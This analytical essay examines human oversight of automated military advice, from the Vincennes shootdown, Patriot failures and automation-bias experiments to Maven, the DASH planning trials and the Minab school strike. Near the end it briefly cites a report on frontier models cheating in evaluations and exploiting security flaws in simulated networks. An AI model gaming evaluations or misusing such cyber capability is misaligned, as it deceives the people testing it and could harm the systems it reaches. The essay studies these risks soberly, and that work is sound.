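The second mistake came in the last half minute before the captain decided to fire. A sailor began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same figures in front of him but passed on the report without looking at them. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men who reported the descent. The large screens the senior officers shared could not show altitude.

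Navy doctors who advised the inquiry suspected "scenario fulfillment", in which people who have settled on an explanation unconsciously distort new evidence to fit it. The crew was in its first battle, exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, and a hard turn at 30 knots had just thrown books and equipment to the floor.

Aegis had the right altitude, but people overrode it with a wrong one. This was almost the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data.

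The captain's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was closing on him and ignoring his warnings. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crist's view fits the captain's behavior better. The captain had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he did not fire when the aircraft reached that distance, so he was apparently still open to evidence.

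If the inquiry had relied only on interviews, it might have wrongly concluded that the airliner dived before the missile hit it. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after it was hit. Crowe also said in his first public account that the aircraft was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that, after the inquiry, the Pentagon planned to change the Aegis displays and give their operators psychological tests.

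### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have engaged it never fired. Patriot was the Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran.

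Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, a number that has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer had room for only 24 binary digits, so its version of 0.1 was too small by about 0.0000000954. By the time of the attack, the battery had been running for more than 100 hours:

- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second
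- 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds
- 0.343 seconds × 1,676 meters a second = 575 meters

*The Patriot Missile Failure*, an online explanation of the error, gives this speed for a Scud. GAO's own table puts the shift at 687 meters, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 meters a second.

The slow clock alone should have had little effect on tracking, which depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both pulse times are too small by the same proportion, the errors nearly cancel. Over one second, the remaining error would shift the missile's predicted position by less than 2 millimeters. Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the errors did not cancel because programmers adapting Patriot to fast ballistic missiles added a more accurate time conversion to only some of the half-dozen places that needed it. The software then subtracted an uncorrected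 time from a corrected one, which left the whole 0.343-second error.

Patriot used the result to choose a small region of sky to search for the missile next, and filtered out everything else. Israeli crews had recorded their systems' performance and found that this region shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. After about 20 hours the shift would reach 50 percent, at which point Patriot could no longer track a Scud.

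The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software five days later. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without telling them how long was too long. Restarting the computer, which took about a minute, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

An officer with the power to approve or reject each shot could not have helped, because the system never proposed one. The officials who had the Israeli figures had the best chance to prevent the failure, but they did not work out the 20-hour limit. Even a correct clock might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

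### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's flight path met those criteria. Its identification equipment also did not respond, probably because of a power fault that the aircrew were not warned about.

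The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They were also watching up to 50 tracks, according to a US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal.

After this accident, commanders tried to add a human check by keeping the launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* how radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target near the false track and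 found the F/A-18.

The officer had either forgotten the mode or never known about it. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and blames the training and the Army's confidence in the system. He has some stake in this explanation because he had warned about overreliance on automation in 1992. However, the British board and the Pentagon's advisers independently found many of the same faults.

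The table separates the faults in the four incidents.

| Incident | Machine | Display and information | Training | Rules and orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Radar data correct | No altitude on the shared screens, and an identity check that stayed on the airfield | Two regional exercises missed because of an early departure | Captains could fire before an attack. The inquiry recommended no change |
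| Dhahran, 1991 | Clock conversion corrected in only some places | Warning to users gave no number of hours | Not a cause in GAO's account | Not a cause in GAO's account |
| Tornado, 2003 | Criteria too broad, and a fault in the aircraft's identification equipment | Missing radio equipment and identification codes | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system | Self-defense rules gave friendly aircraft too little protection |
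| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track | Officer unaware of the firing mode, or forgot it | Rote drills instead of practice in judgment | An order to get ready worked as an order to fire |

Patriot crews had also lost some of their skill at watching aircraft because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, the Army admitted in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

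Patriot's error rate depends on whether its mistaken shots are compared with all coalition flights or only with the targets it fired at. A Defense Science Board (2005) task force put the number of coalition flights at 41,000, so the two mistaken shots come to about one for every 20,500 flights. Patriot units fired at only nine enemy missiles, however, so two of their 11 targets, or 18 percent, were friendly. A crew that knew only the first rate would have had far too much confidence in any particular warning.

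The same task force judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot fired on all nine enemy missiles that threatened the defended areas, and none caused damage or casualties. But tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on how people and equipment fit together, reports that developers assumed operators would make up for these errors and never tested whether they could.

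### Experiments with faulty advice

Accidents show that people can fail to catch an error, but not how often they do. In Smith and McCoy (1991), in *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report on a NASA-funded study, airline pilots and dispatchers had to reroute a simulated flight around bad weather. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three versions of a planning program:

- In the first, they sketched routes on a map themselves.
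- In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the route within those limits that used the least fuel.
- In the third, the computer displayed a recommended route without waiting for a request. They could still sketch others or change the limits.

Each person trained for about two hours and then worked through four cases, thinking aloud. The researchers built one case so that the computer's first suggestion would be poor. These are the early results for pilots in that case:

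| Version | Pilots who chose the poor route |
|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 7 |
| Computer route on request | 0 of 9 |
| Automatic recommendation | 4 of 10 |

The pilots in the third group who had chosen the route called it a very poor choice when they reviewed the options afterwards. They evidently knew enough to reject it but did not apply that knowledge in time. The numbers are small, though. Even if the version made no difference, at least four of the five poor choices would fall in the automatic group about one time in 18. The researchers also chose a case where the program went wrong, so the 40 percent is not an estimate of how often such a program would mislead pilots in service.

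Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured a related effect in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. Students also followed wrong instructions from the aid even when the gauges, which were always accurate, contradicted it. Students may rely on an aid more than professional pilots would, but the flight-planning results suggest that experience does not fully prevent overreliance.

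People do not steadily get better at using AI advice as they learn more about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make some of them more likely to trust AI too much. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, not soldiers working in a crew with lives at stake.

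### Proposing a plan or criticizing one

A poor suggestion does harm, but a good one can prevent mistakes people would make on their own. Suppose pilots choose badly 14 percent of the time without help, 40 percent of the time after a poor suggestion and 5 percent of the time after a good one. The first two figures match the small groups in the flight-planning experiment, and the third is invented. Automatic suggestions would then reduce bad choices overall as long as no more than about one in four is poor. An airline could estimate that share from past flights, but a military staff would find it harder because an enemy can seek out the cases in which the suggestions are poor.

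Waiting for the user to ask for advice may keep much of the benefit. Pilots who requested a route had to decide how much turbulence and rain they would accept before they saw an answer. That probably made them look at the weather for themselves, although the experiment was too small to show that the version that let them request routes was better than the one that only let them sketch.

A critic is a program that looks for faults in a plan a person has made. If a planner produces a bad plan one time in ten, and the critic misses one bad plan in five, only one plan in 50 is both bad and unchallenged. This holds only if the planner and the critic make different mistakes. A critic with no rule about drinking water would pass a plan that sent a frigate to sea without any. A critic can also raise so many needless objections that planners stop reading them.

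A critic, a program that checks a user's judgment against the data, would have suited the *Vincennes*. The crew had labeled the aircraft an F-14 on the shared screen, but Aegis already had evidence against that label. A critic could have displayed a short warning that the aircraft was climbing and that the system had received only a civilian code from it. It would not have needed to identify the aircraft, which Aegis could not do.

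A critic would have been less useful to the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they would first have had to classify the track themselves, with dozens of others on the screen and a minute to decide. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators who tried to control each engagement could not keep up. A program that proposes answers is also more useful when the main difficulty is the number of combinations, as in matching a dozen weapons to a dozen targets. A critic is better when planners have time to form a view and know things that the program does not. TEMPLAR fell between the two, with the planner and the program each filling in part of the same plan.

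### What an approval step can catch

Smith and McCoy thought "keep the person in the loop" was not a very useful design rule, because designers and operators both make mistakes. A designer has to work out which situations can arise, how the computer will perform in each, and how different people will perform with it. The three air-defense cases suggest some answers to the narrower question of approval.

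Human approval works best against errors that contradict something the approver knows and the computer does not. The British board thought that a fuller picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. Without it, the crew had little information with which to question the symbol on their screen. Hawley complains that officials have treated "a warm body at the system's control station" as sufficient human control.

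Having more people check a judgment helps only if they judge independently. On the *Vincennes*, three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached this view independently.

Sometimes a person notices a possible error, but the warning doesn't change the decision. One officer on the *Vincennes* stood up and said that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement went on. Aboard the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, two men identified the flight as civilian and remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing them. An approval procedure therefore needs a rule for what happens when someone raises a doubt, such as holding fire until somebody has read the altitude aloud from the console. Following such a rule takes seconds,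 and in a real attack that delay may mean losing the ship.

Long periods of correct operation make the approver's job harder. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's review, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

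Stricter approval rules can also make a useful weapon ineffective. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defense. A ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction did no harm.

Operators who approve a system's output cannot reliably catch a target that the system never displays, as at Dhahran, or an error that looks the same as a correct answer in the only data they have. For other errors, the catch rate depends on the crew, the screen and the time allowed. An organization can measure that rate by planting wrong answers in exercises without telling the crew which ones they are. The pilots who liked the Army's helicopter associate noticed some of its mistakes, but nobody counted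 the ones they missed.

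## AI in American command and targeting since 2017

American commanders now use AI for much of the work DARPA planned for its expert systems, including finding objects in pictures, matching weapons to targets and drafting courses of action. Much of this happens in one program, the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon effort to cope with more drone video than anyone could watch.

### From drone video to a command system

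The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, and its first job was to use image-recognition models to review drone footage. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes recorded around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, illustrates the scale with an estimate from Maxar, a commercial satellite company. Its chief technology officer estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures.

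Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and built the Maven Smart System, which combines the models' detections with other intelligence on one map. "Maven" can therefore mean either the Pentagon program, which still develops image recognition, or Palantir's software. An accuracy figure for the image recognition is weak evidence of how well the rest of the system works.

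Maven Smart System grew from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official told a conference the number had passed 100,000 by September. The official said the Pentagon was extending the system to "all the commands" and the National Guard Bureau, so not all of these users choose targets. In March the deputy secretary of defense ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal, permanently budgeted program. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management system. Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than twice what Strategic Computing cost over ten years.

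### From sensor data to a strike

CSIS pieced together the way the system works from public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. In a typical case, an officer goes through six steps:

1. The software collects drone video, satellite pictures, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources.
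2. Image-recognition models look for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one.
3. An analyst checks the label and compares it with other information about the same place.
4. The software proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to reach the target.
5. An officer chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen.
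6. Sensors show the result.

Klare (2026) adds in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system can sort targets into lists, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

None of these tasks is new. ADRIES was supposed to do the second, and the Navy's BATTLE program did part of the fourth. But Strategic Computing never connected its systems to one another. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, officers before Maven used eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand. Joining the systems saves a lot of time, but it may also remove some accidental checks, because a person who copies a target from one screen to another may notice that something is wrong.

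Palantir added language models to the system in late 2024, starting with Anthropic's Claude. An officer can type a question about the battlefield in ordinary English, have the model summarize documents, or ask for possible courses of action. A former technical chief of the program said language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image-recognition software. These descriptions come largely from Palantir and former officials, so they are better evidence of what the software can do than of how officers use it in war.

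The choice of language model is also changing. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude, because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic is challenging that designation in court. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Officers could soon be using a different model through the same interface.

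### What supporters claim and what the public can check

| Claim | Source of the claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition makes targeting ten times as fast, and language models add a fivefold gain | An unnamed intelligence official, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* | Counts of targets struck in Iran, but no published timings of the same task with and without the system |
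| About 20 people can match a cell that had more than 2,000 | An assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 | The exercise result, with no equivalent from a war |
| Faster decisions lose nothing in rigor or judgment | CSIS | No published comparison of decisions. Older Pentagon data rated the image recognition below human analysts |
| The technology protects civilians | Palantir | No published measurement of civilian harm with and without it |

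The staffing claim compares the 18th Airborne Corps with the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people consider the most efficient in American history. A hundredfold reduction in staff would be remarkable, even if it applied only to exercises. But the assessment counts roughly 20 people "in" the new cell and more than 2,000 that the old one "benefitted from", so the two figures may not measure the same thing. People outside the cell still have to collect intelligence and keep the databases up to date.

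Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg first published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Its models have probably improved since then, but the Pentagon has not released newer accuracy figures.

Software that correctly identifies only 60 percent of objects could still find more than the analysts do, because it can go through all of the video. If analysts have time for only a tenth of it, they will correctly identify about 8 of every 100 objects that the cameras record, while the software will identify 60. The analysts then have to deal with the software's false alarms, and the published percentages do not show how many there are.

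A correct detection can also lead to a strike on the wrong people. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly recognized a vehicle, and the error was in judging who was inside.

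### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has published more about AI-generated plans than about decisions made with Maven. In 2025 it began the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week trials near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Six companies and one Air Force team wrote software for each of the second and third trials. In the second, the developers first watched officers work without AI, then built tools and revised them, much as FRESH's developers had done at Pearl Harbor.

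The second trial, in July 2025, involved choosing a weapon for each target. The third required fuller plans, for example how a bomber should approach, which aircraft should refuel it and how to suppress air defenses along the way. Officers from Canada and Britain took part alongside Americans.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the software | About 8 seconds for 10 plans | Under a minute |
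| Time for people | About 16 minutes for 3 plans | About 19 minutes |
| Workable plans from the software | "On par" with people overall | 97 percent for the best system |
| Workable plans from people | Similar to the software | 48 percent |

The numbers for DASH 2 come from two accounts that differ in tone. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was as accurate as people after only two weeks of development, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. But in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a Space Force general on the team that ran the trial said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said, it might choose a weapon with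 an infrared sensor for a target hidden by cloud.

As with the frigate's drinking water, the plan was sound except for a fact that the program ignored. The third trial was a poor test of whether developers had solved this problem, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Organizers announced some of its effects themselves, such as a closed airfield. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's account of the trial, quotes the colonel in charge, who said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. That is encouraging, but the team may have missed errors that it did not recognize.

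The most impressive result is the gap between 97 percent and 48 percent. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Air Force itself evaluated the plans. Henley's account omits the judges' names, a definition of "viable and tactically valid", the number of plans, and whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. The MYCIN study of 1979 did better on all four points.

The comparison also favors the software because it sets the best system against a typical human result. If seven equally good programs each produced a workable plan 80 percent of the time, and judges looked at 20 plans from each, the top program would score about 91 percent on average by luck alone. Such luck could have inflated the 97 percent, but it could not plausibly account for a lead of 49 points, so the best system very probably outperformed the officers at this task.

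The meaning of the officers' 48 percent is less clear. If half of air staffs' usual plans were unworkable, commanders would have noticed long ago. The officers may have been working on an unfamiliar problem, under more time pressure than usual, or without the colleagues who would normally check a draft. A fairer test would also give them the whole morning that a staff often has. A workable plan can still be bad, for example if the enemy expects it.

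An officer who took part in the third trial was skeptical at first but came to trust the tools more. She described some of their output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Using the output this way is sensible when there is time to finish the other 20 percent. In the second trial, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At one minute each, an officer would need more than 100 hours to read one program's solutions. The software therefore has to select the few plans an officer sees, so testers need to check how well it ranks plans as well as how many of them would work.

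The Air Force has continued the experiments. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports quicker decisions in a related trial. A DASH trial that ended in September 2026 tested whether air and space staffs face the same difficulties by having a Space Force officer lead a mixed crew. The laboratory's lead for DASH said the workload data supported the idea that they do (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

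### Somalia before and after Maven

A simulation cannot show whether AI leads to more or fewer civilian deaths. Airwars and the news site The Intercept studied the question in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017, according to Manson's book. They published Shabibi's findings on 18 November 2026. The study compares the strikes that Airwars attributes to American forces in the two years before Maven's introduction there with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures, and the last row of the table is based on them.

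| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, but with samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time.

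Looser rules are a strong rival explanation for the additional strikes. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The designation applied for only the last nine months of the earlier period but for all of the later one, so it could have raised the death toll even if AI had no effect.

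The records are also limited because they are minimum counts that depend partly on local reports. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. If the two groups searched differently, that could explain some of the change.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. His more careful conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased harm. The Pentagon could make a much better comparison by separating the strikes made after the rules changed into those that used Maven and those that did not.

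When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about the findings, a spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to deterring wars and to protecting civilians if war breaks out. The reply included no figures for Somalia, and the article has no response from the Pentagon.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. By the White House's count, they had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days, or about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's number. The first day's total depended on much more than the speed of the software, because a military can open a war with targets it has spent years preparing and all the aircraft and missiles it has moved into place.

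Estimates of what Maven added are therefore rough. CSIS calls the first day's pace a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Kane and Chaudhry say only that the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a day from Manson's book. This is presumably the number the system can process, since the campaign in Iran struck far fewer.

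Accounts of the language model's role also differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the model had the more modest job of scanning and summarizing documents, and that people had compiled the lists of fixed targets over decades. The accounts overlap if the model helped select and rank targets already on a list, because it could then have "generated" the first day's targets without discovering any of them.

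The time available to check each target depends on the size of the staff. If 20 people, as in the Army's exercises, split 1,000 targets and each worked for 12 hours, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. Central Command could call on many more people, and they could start before the war, so this is not an estimate for Iran. But a military that uses AI both to strike faster and to cut its staff has less time to check each target.

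The number of strikes did not decide the war either. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven's designers are hardly to blame for that, because the system helps officers find and strike targets, while political and military leaders had to judge whether destroying them would end the war.

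### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts range from about 150 to 175. O'Connor calls the strike one of the deadliest American attacks on civilians since the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner.

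Strong evidence indicates that US forces carried out the strike. The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which neither Iran nor Israel has, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Several news organizations have also cited American officials who confirmed this. But President Trump publicly blamed Iran, and by late September the US government had still not accepted responsibility.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base. In March, officials told the New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the site a target and passed it to Central Command. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, these officials thought AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Albergotti's sources agreed. They said the site would have been on a list that people had prepared in advance and military lawyers had examined. People would have looked at it again in the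 day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite pictures, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

On this account, more AI might have saved the school. Satellite pictures showed its new walls and separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included it. A program that checked every target on the list against public sources would have had a good chance of finding the school.

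In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account, citing officials who took part in the Pentagon's unreleased review. A summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives the main findings. Commercial pictures from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

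According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the review also blamed staffing cuts. The headline overstates AI's role, because the officials listed reliance on AI as one of several causes. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes.

This does not necessarily contradict the reports from March. People could have entered the wrong label years earlier, and Maven could then have recommended the site because of it. As with FRESH's wrong equipment lists, an officer who checked the recommendation against the same database would find that the two matched.

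The evidence for the outdated label is stronger than the evidence for over-reliance on AI. Reports from March and September agree about the label, and old satellite pictures support them. The claim about over-reliance depends on unnamed officials describing what their colleagues expected of the software. Officials may have reasons to blame a program rather than a person, or the reverse. Still, the claim is specific, and it is believable because automation bias has appeared in experiments with much simpler tools.

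Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. If both the company and the officials are right, Central Command's staff were counting on a check that the company did not consider its job. The Patriot's developers had made the opposite mistake when they assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors. Maven could have worked exactly as Palantir specified and still have failed validation, because it did not give some users the warning about old data that they needed.

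Such a warning could be simple. The screen could show when somebody last compared each target with a recent picture, and hold back any target that had not been checked this way for more than, say, a year. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them". This rule would also hold back many genuine targets until an analyst rechecked them, which takes time and people.

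Klare writes that officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike. According to EconoTimes, retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a person made the final decision at Minab. He may well be right, but a person can make the final decision without checking the target.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says CNN reported in July that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. By 26 November the Pentagon had published no findings. It published its inquiry into the *Vincennes* shootdown in the same year as the incident, with evidence from Aegis's recordings. If Maven kept similar records, investigators could establish what it recommended at Minab, what the reviewers saw on their screens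 and how long they looked.

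## How language models differ from expert systems as advisers

A language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text, code or plans on request, could have checked the Minab site against Iranian business listings. An expert system of the 1980s could have done so only if someone had first rewritten every listing as facts that its rules could use. The two kinds of program differ so much that the disappointments of Strategic Computing may be a poor guide to how well a language model can advise a staff.

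During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of a text. Developers then train it further on answers that people or automatic checks have scored. When an officer types a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights hold a great deal of knowledge about ships and radars, but not as a list of rules that anyone could print.

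| | Expert system of the 1980s | Language model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Interviews with experts, written up as rules | Existing text, then further training on scored answers |
| Range of subjects | One narrow field | Most subjects that people write about |
| Unforeseen cases | Ignores any fact that no rule mentions | Usually gives a relevant answer, which may be wrong or incomplete |
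| Stated reasons | The rules that fired | Text that may leave out what decided the answer |
| Repeatability | Same facts, same answer | The answer can change between runs or with the wording |
| Updating | Write a rule and check it against the others | Add a document to the request, or retrain at much greater cost |
| Next version | Developers can list every changed rule | Nobody can list everything that changed |

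### Limits that no longer apply

Knowledge acquisition was the worst bottleneck in building the expert systems of the 1980s. A language model gets most of its knowledge from text that people wrote for other purposes, so developers don't have to interview experts about subjects such as how radars work. Experts still have to supply what no public text contains, such as secret data and the unwritten habits of a particular headquarters.

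Language models can also use documents as they are. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) notes that older expert systems gave consistent results but were often rigid and had trouble with narrative text, such as mission reports and debriefs. A staff gets much of its information from such text. FRESH could rank ships by their readiness ratings, but it could not have used a captain's two-page explanation of those ratings.

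Speed is no longer the main limit. Lockheed's cockpit system could not keep up with a simulated flight in 1988, whereas the software in the Air Force's DASH trials drafted plans in less than a minute. Jack Schwartz objected that AI's methods failed on large problems. His objection applies poorly to language models, because they have improved as developers gave them more data and computing power.

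Today's models carry out long tasks that nobody could have written rules for. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models search a simulated computer network for a hidden string of characters. To find it, a model may have to take apart a compiled program or exploit a security flaw. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

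Given an engineer's report that a frigate has oil in its fresh-water tanks, a current language model will very probably point out to the commander that the crew cannot sail without drinking water, even though nobody has written a rule about it. John McCarthy complained in 1984 that expert systems lacked this kind of common sense.

Adding knowledge to a language model is also easier. In DARPA's story of the radar that lost four aircraft, a language model advising the crew could have taken the enemy's tactic into account as soon as somebody typed a sentence about it, and the crew would not have had to wait days for new software. But nobody would have tested the model with that sentence added, so relying on it would still have been risky.

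The 1980s are therefore a poor guide to what language models can do. Their record is more useful for testing, because several checks that worked on a rule base do not work on a language model.

### Writing a mission analysis

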